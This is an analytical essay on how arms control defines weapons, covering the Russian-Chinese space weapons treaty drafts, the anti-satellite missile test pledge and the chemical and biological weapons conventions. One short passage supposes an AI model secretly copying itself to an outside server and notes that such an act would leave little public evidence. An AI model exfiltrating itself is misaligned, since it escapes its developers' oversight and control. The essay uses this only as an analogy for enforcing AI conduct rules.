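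Satellites built for peaceful work raise the same doubt. A spacecraft that removes debris has to approach an uncooperative object, take hold of it and change its orbit, and it could do the same to a working satellite. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* warns that the treaty would give any government a legal basis for calling a rival's clean-up mission a disguised weapon. Azcárate Ortega and Samson observe that governments trust friendly countries to use such satellites as announced but suspect rivals of planning to misuse them.

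Baines believed that a satellite's design would reveal whether it was meant as a weapon. This is plausible for a satellite that carries an explosive charge, but Krepon objected that nobody is allowed to inspect satellites. Governments first discussed inspecting their payloads in the Eisenhower years, and in 2010 the idea was still "beyond the pale". The chemical weapons ban also depends on purpose, but it has inspectors. Even with inspections, some cases would remain unsettled, since a robotic arm looks the same whether its operator plans to repair a satellite or break it.

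Russia and China's 2008 draft treaty proposed no inspections and left verification to a possible later protocol. Their revised version, the *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014), did the same. It also dropped the word "specially" from the definition of a weapon, which then covered any space object "produced or converted" to do harm. This may make it easier to include a device with several functions, but someone would still have to prove that harm was one of them. The 2014 draft defines "use of force" as an action "intended to inflict damage", whereas the 2008 draft had included temporary disruption. A state that jammed a satellite for an hour could therefore argue that it had intended no damage.

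### The dispute over the PPWT

Russia and China argued that existing treaties cannot fully prevent states from placing weapons in space, which is true of the Outer Space Treaty. In a note accompanying the 2014 draft, they described a binding ban as among the most important ways to strengthen global stability and give all countries equal security. They also worried about missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had barred the United States from putting interceptors in orbit, where they might one day weaken Russia's and China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, and no other agreement replaced this limit.

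The United States' *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2008) objected that the draft banned hostile acts against other countries' satellites but let states build and deploy ground-based missiles, lasers and jammers that could carry out such attacks. The draft would arguably have allowed China's 2007 test, because the target was China's own satellite, so the act was not "hostile". A state could also build orbital weapons, store them on Earth and launch them in a crisis, breaking no rule until the launch. The analysis maintained that no ban on space-based weapons or ground-based anti-satellite weapons could be verified effectively, and added that Russian officials had acknowledged in 2007 that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was unrealistic.

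Reaching Critical Will (2008), the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, agreed that the omission of ground-based weapons was a flaw. It noted that the draft would also have permitted the American shoot-down of February 2008. But it wanted governments to improve the text and extend it to research and testing instead of refusing to negotiate. The United States had complained that the draft's self-defence clause might let a state attack satellites whenever it claimed to be defending itself. Reaching Critical Will replied that the clause merely restated the UN Charter, which likewise bans the use of force and preserves the right of self-defence. Vance had offered to reaffirm that right in 1979 as an alternative to the Soviet exception.

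The 2014 revision met some of the American objections. The earlier draft had allowed a majority of members to amend the treaty and had given its governing body an undefined power to end violations. The revision required consensus for amendments and had the body refer unresolved disputes to the UN, but it did not change the provisions on ground-based weapons or verification. Frank Rose, a senior US arms control official, concluded that the revision "does not address the significant flaws" of the original, as reported in Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space*.

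### Words or interests

The changes each side accepted and refused suggest that wording was a smaller obstacle than unwillingness to accept military limits. Russia and China made procedural concessions, which mattered little to them, but kept the omission that protected missiles like the SC-19. The American analysis objected to the text for several pages, then ended with a policy that no redrafting could have satisfied. For thirty years the United States had opposed any new limit on its military use of space. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *PAROS Treaty*, also links the American refusal to negotiate to the country's large missile-defence programme and its technical lead. Both drafts needed ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the American refusal was enough to keep the treaty from taking effect.

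Two days after Russia and China presented their draft treaty banning space weapons in 2008, the Pentagon revealed its plan to shoot down a failing satellite. In *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*, Krepon found neither the treaty proposal nor the stated reason for the shoot-down credible.

States accept vague bans more easily when none of them badly wants what the ban might forbid. The Outer Space Treaty succeeded in banning weapons of mass destruction from orbit without defining the term. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted it, perhaps because neither saw much military advantage in keeping nuclear bombs in orbit.

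Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a clearer test because it would include interceptors based in orbit. An orbiting interceptor is a space weapon under all three definitions, because it stays in orbit, is designed to destroy missiles, and is a destructive system that operates in space. American officials concluded in 2008 that the PPWT would prohibit such interceptors. The governments still disagree completely, even though they don't need a better definition to decide this case.

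In *Space security governance*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Raju (2026) writes that deploying the Golden Dome missile defence system would make the United States the first country to place weapons in orbit openly. Trump committed $175 billion to the system, while independent estimates range from $161 billion to $542 billion, and many experts doubt that space-based interceptors would be reliable. China and Russia jointly condemned the plan for turning space into a place for weapons and armed confrontation. Raju expects the plan to give them and other countries a reason to seek similar systems. At the UN in late 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The American delegation objected that the resolution mentioned the PPWT, a treaty proposed by China and Russia to ban weapons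 in space, and called the treaty "a failure".

Definitions still matter for the objects in the middle of the table. Two governments that sincerely wanted a ban might reasonably disagree about ground-based interceptors and satellites with robotic arms, but they could start with the easy cases. Governments have not agreed even on orbiting interceptors, which suggests that the hard cases are partly an excuse.

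### From objects to conduct

Recent manoeuvres in orbit show that a satellite's hardware reveals little about whether it is a threat. In March 2025 some US officials said that China was practising "dogfighting" in space after five Chinese spacecraft manoeuvred close to one another. Raju rejects the term because all five belonged to China and nothing indicated preparation for combat. American satellites closely approached a British satellite that September and a French one in December, and the governments announced these as successful joint operations. The movements were broadly similar to those of the Chinese spacecraft, but the British and French had agreed to take part and the allies explained what they were doing. China had released little information about a refuelling spacecraft it launched in January 2025, and when the spacecraft later manoeuvred, American experts speculated about its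 mission. No law explicitly requires a state to give notice of such an approach or to keep a minimum distance.

A rule could meet both requirements without settling whether any of these satellites is a weapon. Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Ichiro Ogasawara, made this argument in 2023, according to The Diplomat's *A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security*. He thought that a definition is very difficult because satellites can have more than one use, but that other countries can more easily observe what a satellite does. Observers can see a manoeuvre without knowing the reason for it, as the dogfighting dispute shows, but a rule on distance or notice would not depend on the reason. A rule with an exception for self-defence would depend on it, and the 1979 talks stalled over such an exception.

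Krepon had reached a similar view in his 2010 post for Arms Control Wonk. He found no definition satisfactory, including his own, and concluded that people who wanted to make space safer were "barking up the wrong tree", because how countries act in space matters far more than how they define weapons. He favoured norms that responsible countries could adopt without a treaty, such as not using satellites for target practice. The Stimson Center had proposed a broader norm of "no harmful interference" with objects in space, which the European Union endorsed. Krepon conceded that governments would argue about what counts as harmful interference, but expected them to find a reasonable answer far more easily than a definition of a space weapon.

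## Rules of conduct in space and what they achieved

In 2020 Britain persuaded the UN General Assembly to discuss what states do in space instead of what counts as a weapon. Its resolution asked governments to say which actions they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening. Until then the United States had opposed the Russian and Chinese draft treaty (PPWT) without offering an alternative, which often left it on the defensive in UN votes, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The British resolution gave the United States and its allies a proposal of their own.

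Governments' replies suggested debris as a place to start. Many called it the most significant threat to the space environment, according to the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). A fragment the size of a bolt can wreck anyone's satellite, so even countries that disagree about weapons have a reason to stop one another from creating more debris.

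### An act that others can see

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile fired from the ground. The collision created at least 1,500 pieces large enough to track, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their return spacecraft. On 18 April 2022 the United States became the first spacefaring country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. That December the General Assembly, in resolution 77/41, called on all states to commit "not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests". Neither the promise nor the resolution is legally binding.

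Nobody has to decide whether a missile is a space weapon to apply this rule. If China took the pledge, it could keep its SC-19 missile and go on testing it against ballistic missiles, and it would break the pledge only by destroying another satellite. Other countries would soon know, because their radars would detect the fragments. Trackers eventually counted 1,790 pieces from the Russian test, of which 300 were still in orbit in February 2023, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* (2023).

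Few acts in AI leave such public evidence. If a model copied itself to an outside server, perhaps only its developer and the server's owner would have a record. A rule of conduct for AI could be as exact as the missile pledge but much harder to enforce.

The word "tests" makes the rule depend partly on purpose again. The United States described its 2008 shoot-down as a way to protect people from toxic fuel aboard a falling satellite, and another government could also claim to be preventing an accident. That claim would be believable only if the satellite were failing, so this loophole is much smaller than the exception for "hostile acts" that the Soviet Union wanted in 1979.

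The pledge also matches the debris problem only roughly. India conducted its 2019 test below 300 kilometres, where thin air drags most fragments down within months. China's 2007 test took place at about 850 kilometres, and most of the debris was still in orbit more than a decade later. The pledge would forbid both tests. It doesn't cover ramming one satellite into another, although the General Assembly acknowledged that other anti-satellite systems might do similar damage. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggests a commitment not to create "large amounts of orbital debris" intentionally. This would cover ramming, but governments would have to agree on what counts as a large amount.

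### Two rival pledges

The UN General Assembly passed Resolution 77/41 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Its voting record lists Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria as the opponents. By September 2023, 37 states, including every member of the European Union, had made the pledge themselves (West, 2024, *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*). More than three quarters of the governments that voted for the resolution had therefore not yet made the pledge. Most of them have no anti-satellite missiles, so their missing pledges matter less than those of China, India and Russia, which have all destroyed satellites.

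Russia promotes a different promise, not to be the first to place weapons in space. The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution supporting it every year since 2014. Its resolution *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2025) lists the states that have made the promise, which also number 37. None of them is in the European Union. China is not on the list, although it wrote the PPWT with Russia.

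| Country | Satellites destroyed by missile | Vote on resolution 77/41 | Pledged not to test destructively | Pledged not to place weapons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1985, 2008 | For | Yes | No |
| China | 2007 | Against | No | No |
| India | 2019 | Abstained | No | No |
| Russia | 2021 | Against | No | Yes |

Both promises concern conduct, but only the Russian one depends on the word "weapon", so it shares the PPWT's problem of definition. The United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) records that France made this objection in November 2025 on behalf of Britain, the United States and itself. France added that Russia might be planning to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. New Zealand objected that a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space could imply approval for being the second, and that it ignores missiles fired from the ground. Mexico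 supports the resolution, but insisted that its vote did not endorse a right to place weapons in space after somebody else has done so.

The Russian resolution still passed the General Assembly by 123 votes to 52, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). India voted for it as a useful first step. Many governments want a ban on weapons in orbit enough to accept a vague one, at least in a non-binding resolution.

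### The case against the test pledge

The main objection to the test pledge is that it leaves the weapons in place. The pledge bans only tests that hit something, so a state that has made it may still build anti-satellite missiles, deploy them, test them without hitting anything, and fire them in a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the American wording does not prevent tests against a simulated target. Pakistan complained in 2025 that the British initiative had "an exclusive focus on behaviors while ignoring the capabilities", and Cuba said that texts of this kind leave open the possibility of using force in space.

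The pledge also seems easiest to accept for states that have already hit a satellite in a test. They know that their missiles work, while a country that has not done so must either trust an unproven weapon or break the rule. The United States also keeps the relevant skills in practice by regularly firing interceptors at ballistic missile targets. Since the end of the Cold War, it had never announced any intention to field a missile dedicated to destroying satellites. It therefore gave up little by making the pledge, and it stood to gain a good deal because it depends on satellites more than anyone else.

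This would be a fair complaint from a country that hopes to develop such a missile. It explains Russia's and China's refusal less convincingly, because they have tested successfully too and would give up about as little. They may care more about what the pledge leaves out, especially American interceptors in orbit. In October 2026 Russia and Belarus again told the UN that they opposed placing any weapons in space, and cited Golden Dome, according to Vesti.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*.

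Other critics object to the idea of "responsible behaviour" itself. During the 2023 UN talks, Venezuela called it subjective and warned that such vague notions could make fighting in space seem acceptable. India also worried about subjectivity. China saw the division into responsible and irresponsible conduct as a political tool, and Iran called it "an oxymoron with political side effects". The objection to the phrase is fair, since a government can easily call its own manoeuvres responsible and a rival's threatening. The missile pledge doesn't have this problem because it forbids a specific act, so a violation is equally clear whether a friend or a rival commits it.

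China also argued that destructive tests are not a major source of debris and that the UN's committee on peaceful uses of space should handle the subject. The first claim is hard to reconcile with China's own 2007 test, which produced more than 3,000 tracked pieces of debris, the most from any single event.

Cuba and Venezuela fear that voluntary rules will replace a binding treaty. The Philippines, speaking for 33 states in 2023, answered that political commitments can support a treaty. Resolution 77/41 also describes the test pledge as an initial measure that could lead to further ones. The PPWT had been stuck for twelve years when Britain introduced its first resolution, so voluntary rules did not cause the delay. They could still prolong it if governments treat the pledge as sufficient.

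### What a few quiet years can show

Missiles destroyed satellites in 1985, 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021. No country had destroyed another satellite this way by July 2026, a little over four years after the American pledge. Curtis Schmeichel, a lawyer at Canada's foreign ministry, told a meeting that month that national pledges had helped to prevent further tests, according to *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026) by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

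A rough calculation shows how little such a gap can prove. If events happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is

*e^(−rt)*

Missiles destroyed four satellites in the 15.25 years from January 2007 to the American pledge in April 2022, or about 0.26 a year. At that rate, the chance of going 4.25 years without a test is about one in three, even if the pledge had no effect. Starting the count with the 1985 test lowers the rate to about 0.14 a year and raises the chance to more than half. Even at the higher rate, the chance would not fall below 5% until late 2033, assuming no tests before then.

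Governments also had other reasons to pause testing. All four countries have now shown that they can hit a satellite, so they have less need to do it again. Russia used a missile in its 2021 test that it had flown several times before then without hitting anything, and it can continue such flights. Debris also threatens the tester's own satellites and crews. NASA estimated that the Russian test doubled the risk from debris to the space station, where Russian cosmonauts also live.

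A change of policy by one of the three countries that have tested but not pledged would be a stronger sign of success. None had joined by the 2023 talks, when China was still playing down the harm. The pledge may have made a test more diplomatically damaging for the country that conducts it, since 155 governments are on record against one, but nobody can measure that effect until a government decides whether to go ahead with a test.

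States have meanwhile continued to interfere with satellites in ways the pledge doesn't cover. *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025) cites a 2022 cyberattack on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. The attack knocked out wind farms in Germany and cut off tens of thousands of customers across Europe. An attacker who can switch off a service this way has little reason to destroy the satellite.

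The pledge also has not kept its supporters from seeking weapons. Britain had been the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not actively pursuing the means to attack satellites. Raju reports that its defence review of June 2025 recommended investing in them, on the ground and in orbit. Britain, which started the UN's work on responsible behaviour, can build such systems without breaking the pledge.

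### Talks about what to talk about

Britain next proposed a UN working group, open to all member states, to recommend rules of responsible behaviour. A General Assembly committee approved it in 2021 by 163 votes to 8, with 9 abstentions. Russia wanted the UN to concentrate on preventing an arms race instead of on security in space generally, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. The group met four times in 2022 and 2023, and more than 70 states took part. It could adopt a report only if no state objected.

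West, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, followed the last session, which began on 28 August 2023. The chair told delegates that he could "smell consensus in the air", and China replied that it smelled tension. The draft report covered far more than missile tests. It described threatening acts as deliberate acts "intended to" disrupt, damage or otherwise interfere with another state's satellites without that state's consent. A rule this broad would have required governments to judge intentions, as the PPWT did.

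Supporters disagreed about how far to go. Switzerland thought the report had to contain recommendations, such as not disrupting critical civilian services. The United States warned against rushing ambitious recommendations, though it offered to let the report mention Russia's no-first-placement pledge, which it had long opposed. Israel considered many of the draft's recommendations premature.

The chair moved the negotiations behind closed doors but gave up after three days. He then proposed a procedural report recording only the group's meeting dates and mandate. Russia, China, Syria, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela opposed even that, so he published a summary under his own name. He later explained that the states blocking agreement would not accept any mention of norms of responsible behaviour. Russia said the outcome showed that the initiative had "fatal" flaws.

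West nevertheless considers the group a success, because states came to understand one another's fears better and 39 of them, from several regions, issued a joint statement at the end in favour of continuing. These gains came mostly among states that already accepted the approach. Opposition in the General Assembly committee has barely changed since 2021, when eight states voted against. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* reports a vote of 166 to 8 for the 2024 resolution on responsible behaviours, and in 2025 a British text that only kept the subject on the agenda received 165 votes to 7.

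After the failure of 2023, the General Assembly approved two new working groups, one on responsible behaviour and one on a treaty. Brazil and Egypt then led an effort to merge them. In December 2024 the Assembly replaced both with a single group on preventing an arms race in space "in all its aspects", which meets for two weeks a year from 2025 to 2028, according to *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2025), a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

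The merger put opponents and supporters of behavioural rules in one group, where they argued about the agenda. According to *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025), the main sticking point in April 2025 was an item meant to balance binding and non-binding measures, because at least one delegation did not want the agenda to include voluntary norms. Some states also refused to adopt an agenda without a programme of work, though the group could not write one without an agenda. Russia compared the meeting to a wedding with the wrong bride. After five days, the group had not agreed on an agenda.

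In July 2025 the group adopted a compromise that divided its work into one track for possible legal obligations and another for voluntary measures. Many subjects, including the deliberate destruction of satellites, appear on both. Samson and West see a risk of repetition but also some value in the overlap, because each side can discuss a problem in the form it prefers and might later connect the two. The compromise settled little of substance. China still wanted the group to discuss what is legal or illegal, not what is responsible, and Russia objected to discussing how existing space law should be interpreted. Nobody mentioned Golden Dome by name, and the American delegation spoke only once, to exercise a right of reply.

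The United States was also becoming a less reliable partner in the wider UN process. It voted against the 2025 resolution on an arms race in space, which passed by 177 votes to 2. It also opposed a Russian and Chinese resolution on transparency and confidence-building measures, again because the text mentioned the PPWT. These measures include giving notice of launches and close approaches, which is much of what supporters of responsible behaviour want. Raju warns that American interceptors in orbit could undermine talks on behaviour, because other states would see them as possible anti-satellite weapons. The US allies that lead those talks have mostly avoided the subject. In 2025 only Canada took a public position on Golden Dome, when its defence minister said the country should join.

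### From pledge to treaty

The group did not meet again until July 2026, when Canada presented a paper on turning the missile-test pledge into a treaty. Schmeichel compared such a treaty to the Partial Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments had first wanted to ban all nuclear tests but distrusted one another and could not agree on verification, so they banned the tests that others could easily detect. He argued that destructive missile tests are also easy to observe, so a treaty against them could work even if nobody can verify a general ban on space weapons.

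The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but its members continued testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. A treaty banning missile tests against satellites could likewise protect orbits from debris while states went on improving their weapons. An important difference is that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had done nearly all the nuclear testing, negotiated the 1963 treaty themselves. By contrast, of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has taken the pledge that Canada wants to make binding.

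Pakistan proposed a broader text at the same session, combining basic obligations for a treaty with voluntary norms. It covers the use of force, deliberate damage to satellites and uncoordinated close approaches, and Pakistan plans to add technical detail later. The VCDNP proposed wording for narrower rules, for example that states should not disrupt satellite services that other countries' air traffic control or emergency services depend on. The Philippines also raised the protection of civilian and humanitarian services, according to its space agency, PhilSA (2026). The United Nations' *Session Program* set the fourth session for 23 to 27 November 2026, halfway through the group's term. The group's recommendations are due in mid-2028.

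Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* reports that Brazil proposed combining the rival approaches in early 2023. Its proposed ban on all destructive anti-satellite tests would combine the Russian pledge on placing weapons with the American pledge on missiles. Brazil also observed that most arms control agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, deal with dual-use technology through rules on both behaviour and capabilities.

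## Chemical and biological weapons and the test of purpose

Brazil's observation holds for arms control in general. *A Security Regime for Outer Space* (West and Doucet, 2022) examines 56 arms control agreements and reports that most combine limits on hardware with limits on behaviour. The bans on chemical and biological weapons add a test of purpose. Factories, hospitals and armies use many of the same chemicals and microbes, so under the treaties, whether a substance is a weapon depends on its owner's purpose.

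### A ban on use alone

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Tuzmukhamedov (2021) writes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* that the original proposal covered only gas, which armies had used widely in the First World War, and that Poland suggested adding bacteria.

The Protocol did not ban making or storing these weapons. Many governments also joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so they promised only not to strike first. The major powers therefore kept large stocks of gas through the Second World War. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the Protocol. The right to retaliate is still a grievance, and in 2023 Iran urged the United States to give up its reservation, according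 to SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats*.

A ban on use is a purely behavioural rule, and a country with a full arsenal can break it within hours. Its enemies know this, so they keep arsenals too. To remove the fear of a sudden attack, governments had to ban possession, which meant deciding which chemicals and microbes count as weapons.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

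Governments first tried to cover chemical and biological weapons in one treaty. When that stalled, they separated the two in 1971 and finished the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) within the year. It took effect in 1975. Article I, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes, and the treaty does not name specific microbes. Article I also forbids equipment designed to deliver these agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

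The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, uses the same idea in more detail. It created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All such chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

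Article II permits four groups of purposes: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. The same substance can therefore be legal for one holder and illegal for another. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but the treaty bans soldiers from using it as a method of warfare.

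The types and quantities of chemical or biological agents that someone holds are evidence of their purpose. If a laboratory says it keeps nerve agent to test gas masks, five grams would fit that explanation but five tonnes would not. The Russian and Chinese draft treaty on space weapons had no such check, since no quantity would reveal the purpose of a satellite with a robotic arm.

In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) defend the biological treaty's definition as resilient and "future-proof" because it can cover technologies that nobody foresaw in 1972. A laboratory that designs a new virus as a weapon breaks Article I even if the virus is not on any list. The definition is much less helpful to an official deciding which of a country's thousands of laboratories to visit.

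### Lists that decide who is inspected

The chemical treaty solves this problem with three lists, called schedules. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for verification, so they do not limit the definition of a weapon. They rank chemicals by danger and how much industry needs them. The amounts below are yearly totals for a single site.

| Category | Examples | Site must declare | Routine inspection |
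|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Above 100 grams for research or medicine; any production for protective purposes | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: some industrial uses | BZ (an incapacitating drug), thiodiglycol | Above 1 kilogram for BZ, 100 kilograms for two other toxic chemicals, 1 tonne for precursors | Above ten times the declaration amount |
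| Schedule 3: large industrial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes produced | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Above 200 tonnes produced, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The other thresholds determine when a company has to report and when inspectors may come to check its report, but they do not cap production.

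The open prohibition covers whatever a weapon-maker might invent, while the lists give companies numerical limits they can look up. Errors in the lists do fairly little harm. If a harmless plant exceeds a limit, its operator has to fill in a form and perhaps receive inspectors for a few days. A secret weapons plant that stays below every limit escapes routine inspection but is still illegal. The system depends on funding, and SIPRI recorded that OPCW inspections fell in 2001 because of a budget shortfall.

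### Thiodiglycol and chlorine

Thiodiglycol shows how the two parts work together. Companies use it in ballpoint ink and to dye textiles, but it is also the immediate precursor of mustard gas, and Iraq bought hundreds of tonnes of it abroad in the 1980s. Thiodiglycol is in the part of Schedule 2 with a one-tonne threshold.

| Holder | Amount a year | Declare? | Routine inspection? | Chemical weapon? |
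|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ink maker | 800 kilograms | No | No | No |
| Textile company | 5 tonnes | Yes | No | No |
| Large ink maker | 40 tonnes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group planning to make mustard gas | 500 kilograms | No | No | Yes |

The group in the last row has less thiodiglycol than the small ink maker and no duty to declare it, yet its stock is a chemical weapon because of what the group plans to do. Routine inspection would never find the group, so police or intelligence services would have to. Prosecutors would then need to prove the plan from evidence other than the stock, such as messages or equipment.

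Chlorine was the first gas to kill on a large scale, at Ypres in 1915, but it is on no schedule. Water companies disinfect drinking water with it and the chemical industry uses tens of millions of tonnes a year, so listing it would produce more declarations than inspectors could handle. Even the last row of the first table leaves it out, because it is not an organic chemical.

A cylinder of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone decides to drop it on a town. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 identified people. Syria denied responsibility, and governments disputed who had carried out the attack, not whether the chlorine was a weapon. Syria did not argue that chlorine's absence from the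 treaty's schedules made it legal, and the treaty's wording would not have supported that argument.

But the definition did not prevent the attack. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared after joining in 2013, but they could not have confiscated all the chlorine, because the country needed it to treat water. For materials this common, a purpose test works mainly as a ban on use and has the same timing problem as the Geneva Protocol.

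### How the lists catch up

In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. No schedule listed these agents at the time, although a chemist from the programme had revealed its existence in 1992. The attack was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, because murder is not a permitted purpose.

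In November 2019, the treaty's members changed the schedules for the first time. They adopted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia, which denied any part in the Salisbury attack. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. From then on, the reporting duties and the one-tonne limit applied to the listed Novichoks.

Less than three months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list, even though the list was written to cover a whole family of chemicals. The poisoning was still illegal, which is a strong argument for using lists only to organise inspections. Navalny survived that attack and died in prison in 2024. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the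 Skripal attack and a chemical believed to have killed Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

Rules based on purpose can also need updating. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where armed men were holding hundreds of hostages. The drugs killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the treaty permits, and members disagreed for years about whether the exception covered such use. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

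That decision narrowed a permitted purpose and left the schedules unchanged. It therefore covers every drug of this kind, including those not yet discovered, while leaving hospitals free to use them as anaesthetics. It took 19 years, longer than the Novichok decision, and Russia voted against it, but a later chemical cannot escape it by being left off a schedule.

The chemical treaty's record is mixed. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, but chemical attacks have continued on a smaller scale. In *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), an interview with the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg, the magazine CBRNe World describes Russia as openly disregarding the treaty and working to undermine the OPCW. If that is right, the treaty's main problem is a powerful member that ignores it, which a better definition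 would not fix.

### The biological treaty without inspectors

The BWC has a similar definition but no schedules, no legally required declarations and no inspectorate. Its members promised to consult one another about problems. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it.

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents, but it expanded its biological weapons programme in the 1970s, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted to the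 programme in 1992.

The definition clearly condemned all this, since nobody needs tonnes of anthrax for peaceful purposes. But outsiders could not see the quantities, and a purpose test does little if the owner can hide the evidence. The treaty may still have helped in other countries. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared. The treaty has near-universal support, with 189 members by UNODA's count, and no government openly claims a right to such weapons.

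### The dispute over lists and thresholds, 1995 to 2001

In 1994 the members agreed to negotiate a protocol to strengthen the treaty. Under the mandate, negotiators were to consider definitions and objective criteria, such as lists of agents and their "threshold quantities", where relevant to specific measures. Russia (2014) quoted this wording in a questionnaire on the treaty.

Russia had insisted on that part of the mandate. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, describes what followed in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). Russia proposed in 1995 that the protocol define more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". It wanted to treat the list of agents as complete instead of as a set of examples. It also proposed a threshold quantity for each agent. A facility holding less would count as complying with the treaty, while holding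 more would be initial evidence of a violation.

Russia argued that the treaty's terms were ambiguous and that the protocol should make clear what is allowed. This is a reasonable concern in general, because a test of purpose may require a government to prove that its laboratories are innocent to rivals who already distrust it. A numerical threshold would protect it from arbitrary accusations. The mandate also explicitly mentioned thresholds, so Russia had grounds to complain when they were left out.

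Western governments objected that the thresholds would create "safe harbors". If the limit for a bacterium were 100 grams, a weapons laboratory with 90 grams would have a legal presumption in its favour, while a vaccine factory with five kilograms would be under suspicion. The problem is worse for biological weapons than for chemical ones because bacteria multiply. Ten doublings turn a gram into a kilogram, and Ward notes that a country could take over an ordinary production plant and grow a substantial quantity from a starter culture within days. A few kilograms might be enough to sicken or kill thousands of people.

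American law already reflected this difference. It regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous agents. It exempts small amounts of listed toxins, which cannot reproduce, but sets no minimum amount for the living organisms.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a company that stays below a threshold is excused from paperwork but is still bound by the ban. Russia wanted thresholds for the biological weapons treaty to help decide whether a country was complying. It also asked for definitions, and an angry Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant.

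Ward believed that Russia wanted to protect a continuing weapons programme. He was not a neutral witness, but Russia's other proposals fit his explanation. They would have excluded evidence from defectors and prevented investigations of suspicious outbreaks such as the one in Sverdlovsk, and neither change was needed for better definitions.

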